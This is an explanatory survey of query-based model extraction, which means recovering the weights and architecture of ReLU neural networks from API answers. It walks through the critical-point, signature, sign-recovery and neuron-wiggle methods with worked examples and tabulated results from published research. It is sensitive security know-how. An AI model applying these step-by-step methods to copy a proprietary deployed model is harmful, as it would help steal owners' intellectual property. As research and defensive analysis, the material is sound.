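# Extracting a neural network's influential parameters and features through queries

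## Queries, answers and what can be learned from them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts to fit example data. Companies often keep the parameters secret and sell only access to the function. A customer sends an input, such as an image or a row of financial data, and receives an answer. Model extraction uses such queries to copy the network. In its most exact form, parameter recovery, the attacker computes the parameters from the answers. Other methods use queries only to find out which parts of an input influenced an answer.

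Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, trace the first work on the problem to 1991. It became a practical concern when Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models running on the commercial services of Amazon and BigML. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, then treated it as code-breaking, in which the parameters are the secret key and the attacker may choose any input and see the output. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that resist this kind of attack. Because networks are designed for accuracy instead, Carlini and colleagues thought it would be very surprising if they resisted it. Attackers often want the copy for a further purpose. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its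 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an attacker who knows the weights can go on to stronger attacks.

### A network as a function

A fully connected network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers x that it receives by a matrix of weights A, adds a list of biases b, and applies an activation function σ to every entry of the result:

x → σ(Ax + b)

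Each entry of that result is a neuron, with its own row of weights and its own bias. Without σ, the whole network would be a single linear function. Most extraction research concerns the activation function ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the network is a linear function within each.

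The architecture is the number of layers, their widths (how many neurons each has) and any further structure in the weights. A network written as 784-128-1 takes 784 inputs, enough for a 28 × 28 image, feeds them to 128 hidden neurons and returns one number. It has about 100,000 parameters.

The last layer has no activation function. In a classifier its outputs are the logits, one raw score y per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities q that add up to 1:

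qᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

The label is the class with the largest probability. A two-class model can use a single logit z and convert it to a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The gradient is the list of rates at which an output changes as each of several numbers changes. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters. An outsider cannot change the parameters, but can change the inputs and observe how the output changes.

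### Solving for the weights of a linear model

The simplest model is f(x) = w·x + b, which has d features and so d weights and one bias. A query at x = 0 returns b. A query with the first feature at 1 and the rest at 0 returns w₁ + b, and subtracting b leaves w₁. For example, if a model with three features returns 1 at zero and then 3, 0.5 and 5 at the three unit inputs, its bias is 1 and its weights are 2, −0.5 and 4. There are d + 1 unknowns and each answer gives one linear equation, so d + 1 queries are enough and fewer are not. Less conspicuous inputs, such as random ones, also work if the equations are independent, and the attacker can send them all in one batch.

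Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions, applies a sigmoid to this function to get a probability p. Inverting the sigmoid with z = ln(p/(1 − p)) makes the equations linear again. For example, a probability of 0.881 gives a logit z of 2.0. Tramèr and colleagues used this method to recover every two-class logistic model they trained, with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on all test inputs, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. At Google's prices of the time, an attack cost under ten cents. The cost depends only on the number of features, not on the amount of training data.

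For models with more than two classes, Tramèr and colleagues treated the softmax equations as non-linear and solved them numerically. They used 530 queries to reach perfect agreement with a five-class model that had 530 parameters. Dividing one probability by another cancels the softmax denominator, so ln(q₁/q₂) = y₁ − y₂. These differences are linear in the unknowns, so 106 queries would be enough for the five-class model, which has 105 features, if the scores were exact. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to neural networks.

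Such simple algebra does not work for a network with a hidden layer. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 parameters, and had to fit a copy to its answers by gradient descent, which can settle on a wrong solution. The copy agreed with the target on 98.7% of test inputs after 2,225 queries, and on 99.96% after 11,125. Even agreement this close does not guarantee that the copy's weights match the target's.

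The direct approach survives in another form. A finite difference estimates the slope of f at x in the direction of feature i from two nearby queries:

slope ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h

Here h is a small step and eᵢ is the input with 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere. The queries to the three-feature model above were finite differences with h = 1. The estimate is exact at any step size for a linear function, and exact for a ReLU network if both inputs lie in the same linear region. If the inputs straddle a critical point, where a neuron switches on or off, the slope jumps between them, and attackers exploit that jump. For smooth activation functions, the estimate improves as h shrinks, until rounding error outweighs the gain. If each answer may be off by u, the slope may be off by 2u/h. With answers rounded to three decimals and a step of 0.01, the slope can be off by 0.1, which is too much for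 recovering weights precisely. This is why Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker sees 64-bit numbers. A full gradient at one input takes d + 1 queries, or 785 for a 28 × 28 image.

### What the interface returns

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes five kinds of answer, and later work has kept this list. The table shows each kind for a made-up four-class classifier whose logits for a picture are 2, 1, 0 and −1.

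| Kind of answer | What comes back | What follows about the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Label | cat | Cat has the largest |
| Label with score | cat 0.644 | One equation that mixes all four |
| Top-k scores, k = 2 | cat 0.644, dog 0.237 | Cat is 1.0 above dog |
| All scores | cat 0.644, dog 0.237, fox 0.087, owl 0.032 | Cat is 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 above the others |
| Raw output | 2, 1, 0, −1 | The logits themselves |

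When a model returns only a label, a small change to the input usually leaves the answer unchanged. If the model has a single output, the attacker learns only whether f(x) is above zero (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*). The attacker can measure slopes only at the boundary where the label flips, and finding that boundary takes many queries. The label-only attacks of Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries as their equation-solving attacks.

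A score makes small changes visible. In a two-class model, it also determines the logit, because the probability of one class fixes that of the other. With more classes, a single score is much less useful because its denominator depends on every logit. Canceling that denominator requires dividing by a second score.

When an interface returns only the top-k scores, the classes on the list change with the input. If two queries return lists with fewer than two classes in common, the attacker has no logit difference to compare between them. The 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues handles this by moving the two inputs towards each other until their lists share two classes. Most attacks then succeed, though they need extra queries. An interface that returns all scores avoids the problem but still hides one number per query, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged.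 An interface that returns the raw logits reveals that number too.

How much a query reveals depends on the precision of the answer as well as its kind. An interface that rounds probabilities to three decimals returns 0.0004 as zero, so taking the logarithm no longer recovers that logit.

### Degrees of success

An attacker copying a target model may aim for what Jagielski and colleagues call task accuracy, the share of inputs the copy gets right, or fidelity, the share on which the copy and the target give the same answer. These aims conflict wherever the target is wrong, because a faithful copy has to repeat the mistake.

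Functional equivalence is the limit of fidelity: the same output on every possible input. Computers round, so Carlini and colleagues work with a graded version. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if, for x drawn from S,

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

The outputs of the copy and the target may differ by at most ε, except on a share δ of the inputs. When δ = 0, this limit applies to every input. Label-only attacks cannot recover the scale of a single-output model, because doubling its output never changes the sign, which determines the label. Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore accept a copy that equals the target times some positive constant.

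The choice of S matters a lot. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of an image classifier on the classifier's answers, a technique called distillation. Even when a copy began from the target's starting weights and saw the data in the same order, it agreed with the target on only 93.7% of test images and 65.7% of uniformly random inputs. The remaining source of difference was slight unpredictability in the arithmetic of graphics processors. With agreement this low, training on a target's answers is a poor way to achieve functional equivalence, though it can produce a competent imitation.

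Direct recovery also has theoretical limits. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that output zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, so an attacker learns nothing until a query falls in that fraction. For 8-bit images, such a network with 30 hidden neurons can require on the order of 256¹⁰ queries, or about 10²⁴. They also prove that deciding whether two networks are equivalent is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is likely to exist, even for someone who has both sets of weights. NIST cites this as a proof that extracting an equivalent model is NP-hard, but the theorem covers checking equivalence rather than extraction. Both results concern the worst case, and neither rules out efficient attacks on the networks people train in practice.

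Some attackers seek only partial facts, such as the width of a layer. These facts are useful in themselves, and many attacks on the weights assume that the architecture is already known. Liu and colleagues removed that assumption for the convolutional layers of image networks, in which each neuron looks at a small window of the image. The weights recovered for such a neuron are zero outside its window, so the pattern of zeros reveals the window's size and how far it moves from one neuron to the next. They exactly recovered the architecture of every network they tested, with few extra queries, both from raw outputs and from labels alone.

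### Why the original weights stay out of reach

Even unlimited queries cannot recover the weights exactly as the owner stores them, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Swap two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, and no output changes. Rescaling is the other freedom. A ReLU neuron with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight v contributes

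v · max(0, w·x + b)

to the next layer. Double w and b, halve v, and the contribution is the same. Any positive factor works, because max(0, λz) = λ·max(0, z) when λ is positive. In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026), the count for a layer of n neurons comes to n free scaling factors and n! orderings. For 20 neurons that is already about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

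*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues the different symmetries of other components. The tanh function does not allow rescaling, but flipping the signs of both the incoming and outgoing weights of a neuron leaves the network's output unchanged. For two of the weight matrices in a language model's attention layers, multiplying one by any invertible matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse also leaves the output unchanged, which allows far more freedom than one scaling factor per neuron.

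These ambiguities matter little to the attacker, because any member of the family gives the same outputs and the freedom is small next to what queries can determine. In a ReLU network with 100,480 parameters and 128 hidden neurons, rescaling removes 128 unknowns and leaves 100,352. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that nearly every ReLU architecture has a region of parameter settings for which reordering and rescaling are the only ambiguities. But they also constructed regions where further ambiguity persists although no neuron is superfluous, so the theorem does not guarantee that any particular trained network is free of it. Another exception is a neuron that never switches on, because its incoming weights could be almost anything without changing the answer to any query.

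### Two meanings of "influential"

An influential parameter is one that would alter the output most if it were changed. An influential feature is a part of the input that drives a given output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes component attribution, which scores parts of the model, from feature attribution, which scores parts of the input.

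In a linear model, a feature can have no influence on the output even when its weight has a large one. The slope of f(x) = w·x + b with respect to feature xᵢ is wᵢ, while the slope with respect to weight wᵢ is xᵢ. A lending model might receive the year of the application, 2026, and give it a weight of zero. The year would then have no effect on any decision, but raising its weight by 0.01 would move every score by about 20.

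*Parameter-Level Attribution of Symmetry in Trained Networks Through Parameter-Wise Functional Sensitivity* (Muriithi, Thapar and Berndt, 2026) defines a parameter's influence as the average size, over many inputs, of the derivative of the network's output with respect to that parameter. Some parameters can have much more influence than others. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), changing certain weights of a language model by 0.0001 moved its error 3 to 72 times as much as the same change to random weights. However, rescaling a network's weights can change the ranking of its parameters without changing the function it computes. When such a rescaling doubles a neuron's incoming weights, the output becomes half as sensitive to each of them. The parameters of a recovered copy can therefore rank differently from those of the original unless the attacker normalises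 both networks in the same way.

Measuring the influence of features and parameters also requires different access. An outsider can measure a feature's effect with queries alone, using finite differences. Measuring a parameter's effect requires changing the parameter, which an outsider can do only in a copy of the model. In a linear model, the slopes with respect to the features are the weights, so measuring the slopes also provides the copy. In a deep network, the slope at any one input combines weights from every layer, so the outsider has to find inputs that make it possible to separate them.

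## Recovering the weights of ReLU networks from numerical outputs

Usually only one neuron switches on or off between two adjacent linear regions of a ReLU network, so subtracting the regions' gradients isolates that neuron's weights. Carlini and colleagues used this in an attack that recovers a network layer by layer. The attacker searches for inputs at which a neuron switches, measures the gradient on both sides, and computes the neuron's weights from the difference. The attacker then works out which differences come from the same neuron, determines each neuron's sign, and repeats the process on the next layer.

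A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show most of these steps:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·max(0, x₁ − 2x₂ + 1) − 3·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2)

We call the neurons P and Q, in that order. The attacker knows there are two neurons but sees only the values of f.

### Finding critical points on a line

A critical point of P is an input at which x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 is zero. With two inputs, these points form a straight line, and with more inputs they form a flat surface called a hyperplane. To find a critical point, the attacker queries the network along a line through the input space and looks for places where the slope of the output changes.

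On the line x₂ = 0, the output and slope are both 0 at x₁ = −3. At x₁ = 4, the output is 4 and the slope is −1. The slopes differ, so at least one neuron switches in between. If only one did, the straight pieces extended from the two ends would meet at its critical point. They meet at x₁ = 8, outside the interval, so more than one neuron must switch. The attacker therefore splits the interval, say at x₁ = 0.5, where the output is 3 and the slope is 2. The pieces from −3 and 0.5 meet at x₁ = −1, and the pieces from 0.5 and 4 meet at x₁ = 2. One query at each point confirms the predicted outputs, 0 and 6.

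Computing the intersection locates the point in one step. Repeatedly halving the interval would also work, but it would take another query for each further bit of precision. The confirming query can give a false positive if several neurons switch inside the interval and the output happens to match the prediction anyway. Carlini and colleagues say this does not occur in practice.

### Reading the weights from the jump

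A neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight v adds v·w to the gradient while it is active and nothing while it is inactive. Every other neuron stays in the same state across the crossing, so its contribution cancels when the attacker subtracts:

gradient on the active side − gradient on the inactive side = v·w

Finite differences give the gradients on both sides of each point. The gradient of f is (0, 0) just to the left of (−1, 0) and (2, −4) just to the right, so the jump is (2, −4). At (2, 0), the gradient changes from (2, −4) to (−1, −7), a jump of (−3, −3).

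The jump gives the product of v and w but neither separately. Dividing each jump by its first entry removes the unknown factor and leaves (1, −2) for P and (1, 1) for Q. Each neuron's input is zero at its critical point, which determines its bias. For P, 1·(−1) + (−2)·0 + b = 0 gives b = 1. For Q, 1·2 + 1·0 + b = 0 gives b = −2. These weights and biases, correct up to a common factor for each neuron, are the signatures.

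For a 28 × 28 image, estimating two gradients takes 2 × 785 = 1,570 queries at each critical point. If the interface returned gradients as explanations, nearly all of these queries would be unnecessary.

### Grouping the observations by neuron

A second search line, such as x₂ = −1, crosses the same neurons. Along it, P switches at x₁ = −3 and Q at x₁ = 3, with the same jumps as before. An attacker who travels along the line in the opposite direction measures (−2, 4) instead of (2, −4), but the signature is still (1, −2). The attacker can therefore match signatures to identify which critical points belong to the same neuron.

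In a deeper network, the same comparison separates the first layer from the rest. A first-layer neuron acts directly on the input, so its signature is the same wherever the attacker measures it. A later neuron receives the input only through the earlier neurons that are active, so its boundary bends wherever an earlier neuron switches on or off. Because the attack treats every neuron as a first-layer one, it computes a different signature on each piece of that boundary. Carlini and colleagues therefore keep the signatures that recur and discard those that appear only once. If each critical point is equally likely to belong to any of the N neurons, the attacker needs well over N log N critical points to find every neuron at least twice.

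### Why the sign stays open

The signature of P fits two different neurons. One is active where x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 is positive, and the other has all its weights and its bias negated, so it is active on the opposite side. The jumps cannot distinguish them, because for any number z

max(0, z) − max(0, −z) = z

Replacing 2·max(0, z) with 2·max(0, −z) changes f by −2z, which is a linear function of the input. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so the difference in gradient between the two sides of the critical point is (2, −4) in both cases, and the critical point stays in the same place. The two versions of f are still different functions, so the attacker has to choose between them.

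The gradient on one side, taken by itself, settles the matter. In any region it is the sum of the contributions of the active neurons only. At the origin the gradient of f is (2, −4), and the attacker writes it as a combination of the two signatures:

c₁·(1, −2) + c₂·(1, 1) = (2, −4)

The only solution is c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 0, so P is active at the origin and Q is not. Both signatures already have the right sign, since x₁ − 2x₂ + 1 equals 1 at the origin and x₁ + x₂ − 2 equals −2. Adding the last layer, a linear function of the two neurons' outputs, makes the copy exact. Its weights are 2 and −3, from the jumps, and its bias is 0 because f(0, 0) = 2.

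### Neurons with more effect are easier to find

The size of the jump also determines how easily an attacker can detect a neuron. Along a search direction d of length 1, the slope changes by v·(w·d) at the crossing. If each answer may be off by up to u, the difference between two slopes measured with a step h may be off by up to 4u/h, and a jump smaller than that can be mistaken for rounding error.

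A small jump in slope also makes the critical point harder to locate precisely. The critical point is where two straight pieces meet, so an error that raises one piece by e moves it by e divided by the change in slope. In the example, an error of 0.001 moves P's critical point by 0.0005. If Q's outgoing weight were −0.01 instead of −3, the same error would move Q's critical point by 0.1, and the recovered bias would be wrong by the same amount.

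The formula implies that neurons with more effect on the output should be easier to find and to recover precisely. Several papers report parts of this deduction. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, found that the worst location errors come from flat regions, where the slope hardly changes, and they leave out such points when they refine the weights. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, warn that an attack that uses a single output can miss a neuron whose jump in that output is too small. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, note that in label-based attacks, a crossing with no effect on later layers may not be visible at all.

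"Effect" here means the size of the bend, |v| times the length of w. Rescaling a neuron does not change this product, so it is a fairer measure of influence than either weight alone. But it differs from the neuron's total contribution. A neuron that is active on every input may contribute a great deal, but it never produces a critical point, and its contribution merges into the linear part of the next layer. A neuron that rarely switches is hard to find, however large its bend, because few search lines reach its boundary.

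### Removing a layer and repeating

Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its output for any input without a query. The remaining layers form a network with one layer fewer, and the same attack applies, with two complications.

The attacker can no longer change one input at a time in the second layer, because its inputs are the outputs of ReLU neurons, which are never negative and on average are zero about half the time. So the attacker moves the original input in many random directions, calculates how each move changes the second layer's inputs, and measures the jump along each direction. Each direction gives one linear equation in the unknown weights.

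The equations don't determine the weights from inactive neurons, since those neurons output zero for all inputs near the critical point. Each critical point therefore yields a signature with blanks. Suppose one critical point gives (2, −4, ?, 6, ?) and another gives (−1, 2, 5, ?, ?). In both, the second weight is −2 times the first, which suggests that the two points belong to the same neuron. Multiplying the second list by −2 puts it on the same scale as the first, and combining them gives (2, −4, −10, 6, ?). To fill the last blank, the attacker follows the neuron's boundary into a region where the missing input is active.

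According to Carlini and colleagues, rounding errors grow from layer to layer. The first layer's weights initially have an error of about 10⁻⁶, which grows to about 10⁻⁴ in the second layer and can make the third unrecoverable. They therefore correct each layer before moving on to the next. They use the rough weights to compute points where a neuron should switch on or off, query nearby to find where it actually switches, and solve for the weights that make its input zero at all the corrected points. This reduces the relative error from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ or better.

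### The results of 2020

The largest network that Carlini and colleagues copied had the architecture 784-128-1, with 100,480 parameters. The attack took about 3 million (2^21.5) queries and under an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸ (2^−25) on any input in the tested domain. After they matched the order and scale of the copy's neurons to the original's, no weight was off by more than about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. An earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues used about 1.2 million queries on the same architecture, but its worst-case error was above 30.

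Their deeper networks were much smaller. A network with two hidden layers (80-40-20-1) had 4,020 parameters and took about 370,000 queries. One with three hidden layers (40-20-10-10-1) had 1,110 parameters and took about 230,000. This was still a large advance for networks with more than one hidden layer. On a 10-20-20-1 network, a rival method by David Rolnick and Konrad Körding failed in all ten attempts, while Carlini and colleagues succeeded with about 140,000 queries.

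The attack rests on six assumptions:

- The attacker knows the architecture.
- The attacker may submit any input, including ones that are not valid images.
- The model returns its raw output.
- The model computes in 64-bit arithmetic.
- The output is a single number.
- Every activation function is a ReLU.

Carlini and colleagues regarded only the last assumption as fundamental, because a smooth activation function has no critical points. Assuming a single output is a convenience, since an attacker can ignore the others. The output need not be raw either, because the bends remain visible after a softmax, as Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) point out in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. Returning only labels, or adding noise, stops the attack in this form.

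### Signs in polynomial time

The method above for finding the signs of P and Q needs at least as many independent directions as there are neurons. A layer wider than its input has too few, so many combinations of signatures add up to the same gradient. Deep layers have the same problem even when they are narrow, because every inactive neuron in the earlier layers removes a direction in which the attacker can change the layer's input.

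In such cases Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs. To test a combination, they gathered many critical points of one neuron in the next layer. If the signs are right, a single set of weights and a bias makes that neuron zero at all of these points, which is almost certainly impossible if they are wrong. The number of queries grows in proportion to the width of the layer, but the computation doubles with every neuron, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations.

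Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with three polynomial-time methods. One solves a system of equations, as in the example, and settles a whole layer of n neurons with n + 1 queries. It works where the attacker has enough independent directions, which usually means the first two layers or a network that narrows by about half at every layer. Another works only on the last hidden layer. A fixed linear function connects that layer's neurons to the output, so the attacker can combine observations from anywhere in the input space into one system of equations.

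For the layers in between, they introduced the neuron wiggle. From a critical point of the neuron, the attacker takes a small step that changes the neuron's input as much as possible, then takes the opposite step from the same point. The neuron passes the change on only on its active side, so the side with the larger change in output is probably the active one. At Q's critical point (2, 0), where f = 6, a step of 0.1 along (1, 1) leads to (2.1, 0.1), where f = 5.2, a change of 0.8. The opposite step leads to (1.9, −0.1), where f = 6.2, a change of only 0.2. The attacker therefore concludes, correctly, that Q is active where x₁ + x₂ − 2 is positive.

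The change of 0.2 comes from P, whose output also changes with the step. In a wide layer, the contributions of other neurons can outweigh that of the neuron under test. If that neuron contributes 1 and the others together contribute −3, the output changes in magnitude by 2 on the active side and by 3 on the inactive side, and the test gives the wrong sign. Canales-Martínez and colleagues therefore repeated the test at 200 critical points per neuron and took a majority vote.

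They ran the attack on a network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes. The network had 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. Finding the signs of all 2,048 hidden neurons took about half an hour on a 256-core computer. The experiment started with the correct signatures, so it showed that finding the signs was now practical for a network of this size, but left open whether anyone could obtain the signatures.

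### Where the attack stalled

In *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction*, Foerster, Mullins and colleagues (2024) combined the 2020 signature method with the new sign method in one program and timed them together. For the second layer of a 50-25-25-1 network, they reported that the old search for signs took about 36 hours, while the methods of Canales-Martínez and colleagues took 5 seconds. Recovering the signatures, long thought the easy part, took about 29 seconds and had become the bottleneck.

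Foerster and colleagues then made sign recovery up to 14.8 times as fast by using only 15 critical points per neuron. The majority vote settled after 10 to 15 points, and continuing to 200 rarely corrected a wrong sign. The neurons that remained doubtful tended to have weights close to those of others in their layer, so no change in the input could affect one without affecting the others. For these neurons, they try both signs and attack the next layer under every combination, since wrong combinations soon produce errors. In their tests, no more than ten neurons were uncertain or wrong, which limits the number of parallel runs to about a thousand.

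An attacker has good reason to recover every sign correctly. In a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, one wrong sign in the second layer reduced test accuracy to about 95% of the original's. Five wrong signs reduced it to between 55% and 68%, and 28 wrong signs reduced it to 27%. The damage is worse when the attacker extracts the layers in order, because a single wrong sign makes the next layer's signatures wrong.

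The benchmarks were uneven. Foerster and colleagues report that earlier tests of the full attack used networks trained on random data, although Carlini and colleagues describe their largest network as trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The training data can greatly affect the running time. For a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, recovering the second layer's signatures took 135 seconds after training on random data and 4,650 seconds after training on MNIST. With a different random seed for the training, the MNIST figure fell to 496 seconds. Networks trained on real images have many weights near zero and many neurons that seldom activate, and it takes a long search to find an input at which such a neuron switches on. Foerster and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the training data, the layer under attack, the hardware and results over several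 seeds.

With their improvements, extracting an MNIST network with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters took 98 minutes, down from at least 150. But on a deeper network, with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each, they stopped the attack on the fourth layer after 36 hours, having recovered 6 of its 16 neurons. They recovered no neurons in the eighth layer.

### Reaching eight hidden layers

Liu and colleagues traced the failure to two flaws in the signature method that hardly show in shallow networks.

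One problem is that the attacker may have too few equations to determine a neuron's weights. Suppose that at some critical point two neurons are active in the first layer and three in the second. However the attacker changes the input, the second layer's outputs can move in only two independent directions. That gives two equations for the three weights leading into a third-layer neuron. The original attack would pick one of the many solutions, usually a wrong one. Deeper layers are more likely to have an earlier layer with too few active neurons. In the fourth layer of an MNIST network with eight neurons per layer, only about 6% of critical points gave a unique solution.

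Liu and colleagues instead keep the whole set of possible solutions at each critical point. Each set contains the true weights, so intersecting the sets from two critical points of the same neuron can leave a single solution. To avoid combining points from different neurons, they accept an intersection only when the equations outnumber the unknowns, because unrelated sets would then almost never intersect. This made at least 90% of the critical points in the layer under attack usable.

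The other flaw is interference from deeper layers. Critical points of neurons deeper than the layer under attack can have matching signatures, which Carlini and colleagues had assumed never happens. Two such points match when they activate the same neurons in all the layers in between. The match then looks like a neuron in the layer under attack, though no such neuron exists. To detect these false neurons, Liu and colleagues extend each candidate's supposed boundary to about a hundred places where it crosses boundaries already recovered, and query the target there. If the real boundary has bent away, it belongs to a deeper layer. They also drop candidates that rest on few critical points, are missing many weights, or often match points that have already failed the test.

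Interference decreases as networks get wider, because two points are less likely to activate exactly the same neurons. In the fourth layer of a network with 16 hidden layers of 256 neurons, 100,000 critical points produced 189 candidates, of which only three were spurious. Wide layers take longer to process, however, because the time needed to compute intersections grows quickly with the number of points.

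To recover the signs, they use the neurons on which the wiggle is most reliable to reduce the number of unknowns in the system of equations, which then determines the signs of the doubtful neurons. On the MNIST network with eight neurons per layer, the wiggle alone got every sign right in only two of the seven layers tested, while the combined method did so in all seven. The combined method also got every sign right on the 256-neuron CIFAR-10 network, where the wiggle alone made 15 mistakes. In both comparisons, all earlier layers were known exactly.

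Together these changes produced the first complete attack on networks with eight hidden layers that starts from queries alone and runs in polynomial time. Liu and colleagues used it on two networks with eight neurons per layer, one trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and recovered 99.7% and 99.9%, respectively, of the weights that can affect the output. These percentages overstate the attack's success in deeper layers, because more than nine tenths of the weights in such networks are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover. In the last four hidden layers of the MNIST network, the share recovered was between 85% and 93%.

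Coverage, the share of inputs on which no missing weight affects the output, is a more informative measure. It was about 75% for the MNIST network and 73% for the other. On roughly those shares of inputs, the relative error of the output was at most 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁴, respectively. Each input coordinate ranged from −1,000 to 1,000, so these figures do not measure how often the copies agree with the originals on real pictures.

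More queries would close only some of the gaps. Certain weights affect the output on some inputs but never show up in a jump, because the sending neuron is inactive wherever the receiving neuron switches. One such weight caused most of the loss of coverage in the seventh layer of the MNIST network.

With 16 neurons per layer, the complete attack failed at the seventh hidden layer, where it found 12 of the 16 signatures, but too imprecisely to determine the signs. When Liu and colleagues gave the attack exact copies of all earlier layers, it recovered at least 93% of the relevant weights in every layer of the same architecture. Accumulated rounding error is therefore the main limit on depth.

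### Cheaper and more precise signatures

Two papers from 2026 improve individual steps. Duan and Tang (2026), in *Geometric Critical Point Screening*, sort critical points by layer before using queries to find their signatures. They search along three parallel lines in the same plane. A first-layer boundary is straight, so its three crossings must lie on a straight line, while a deeper boundary may bend between them. In the two-neuron example, P switches at x₁ = −1, −3 and −5 on the lines x₂ = 0, −1 and −2, and these three points lie on a straight line. The same test works for the second layer within a region where every first-layer neuron is active, provided that the network has more inputs than first-layer neurons.

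On an MNIST-sized network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, Duan and Tang recovered the first layer's signatures in 1.7% of the time and with 3.2% of the queries that existing methods needed. For the second layer, they needed 3.7% of the time and 0.1% of the queries. The gain for a complete attack is smaller. When Liu and colleagues attacked a network of this shape, the first two layers took only 19 of the 103 minutes spent on signatures.

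Abad and colleagues make better use of each answer. A classifier with ten classes returns ten numbers per query, and the attacks described so far measure jumps in one of them. When a neuron switches, the gradients of all ten outputs jump, and every jump is a multiple of the same weights w. The ten jumps form a matrix

Δ = c·wᵀ

where c lists the neuron's effect on each output. Measurement errors disturb the pattern, and a standard technique, singular value decomposition, finds the w that fits all ten rows best. Rows with large jumps count for more, and a neuron that barely shows in one output may be plain in another. None of this costs an extra query.

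They compared this method with the 2020 method on networks with one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons, giving both the same critical points. In 64-bit arithmetic, both found the direction of the weights almost exactly. In 32-bit arithmetic on networks trained on MNIST, the new method reduced the typical worst error in a neuron's normalized weights and bias from 0.004 to 0.0008, and used 1,570 queries per neuron instead of about 6,200. In 16-bit arithmetic, both methods failed on the trained networks, with errors of about 0.2, and only about 1% of the attempted crossings were usable.

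Within a linear region, the error in a measured slope shrinks as the step grows. Abad and colleagues found that longer steps reduced the error to about 10⁻¹⁵ in 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, longer steps made the measurements worse because the attacker could no longer tell reliably where a linear region ended. About half of the steps that passed the check for staying within one region had crossed into another. Better measurement of single neurons may help with the rounding errors that stop the attack in deep networks, but Abad and colleagues have not built it into a complete attack.

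### Distance from deployed networks

The table lists the main results. 8⁽⁸⁾ means eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, and a dash means that no figure was given. Carlini and colleagues measured absolute errors, while Liu and colleagues measured errors relative to the output.

| Work | Network | Parameters | Result | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Complete, error at most 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 million | Under 1 hour |
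| Carlini and colleagues | 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | Complete, error at most 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 230,000 | – |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | 3072-256⁽⁸⁾-10 | 1.2 million | Signs only | – | Half an hour, 256 cores |
| Foerster and colleagues | Two hidden layers, MNIST | 16,721 | Complete | – | 98 minutes |
| Liu and colleagues | 784-8⁽⁸⁾-1 | 6,800 | Error at most 3 × 10⁻⁵ on 75% of inputs | 300 million | 1 hour 47 minutes |
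| Liu and colleagues | 3072-8⁽⁸⁾-10 | 25,000 | Error at most 4 × 10⁻⁴ on 74% of inputs | 930 million | 19.5 hours |
| Liu and colleagues | 784-16⁽⁸⁾-1 | 14,500 | Stopped at the seventh hidden layer | – | – |

Researchers have so far recovered wide networks or deep ones, but not networks that are both. The CIFAR-10 network with 1.2 million weights is not an exception, because the attackers were given everything but the signs. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 25 million parameters, a thousand times as many as the largest network with eight hidden layers that anyone has copied from queries alone, and large language models have billions or more.

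Deployed networks also differ in kind from those in the table, which are plain stacks of fully connected ReLU layers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues argue that their method also works on convolutional layers, which are a special case of fully connected ones, but it does not cover smooth activation functions. Many deployed models compute in 16-bit arithmetic, and the methods that Abad and colleagues tested failed on even a single hidden layer at that precision.

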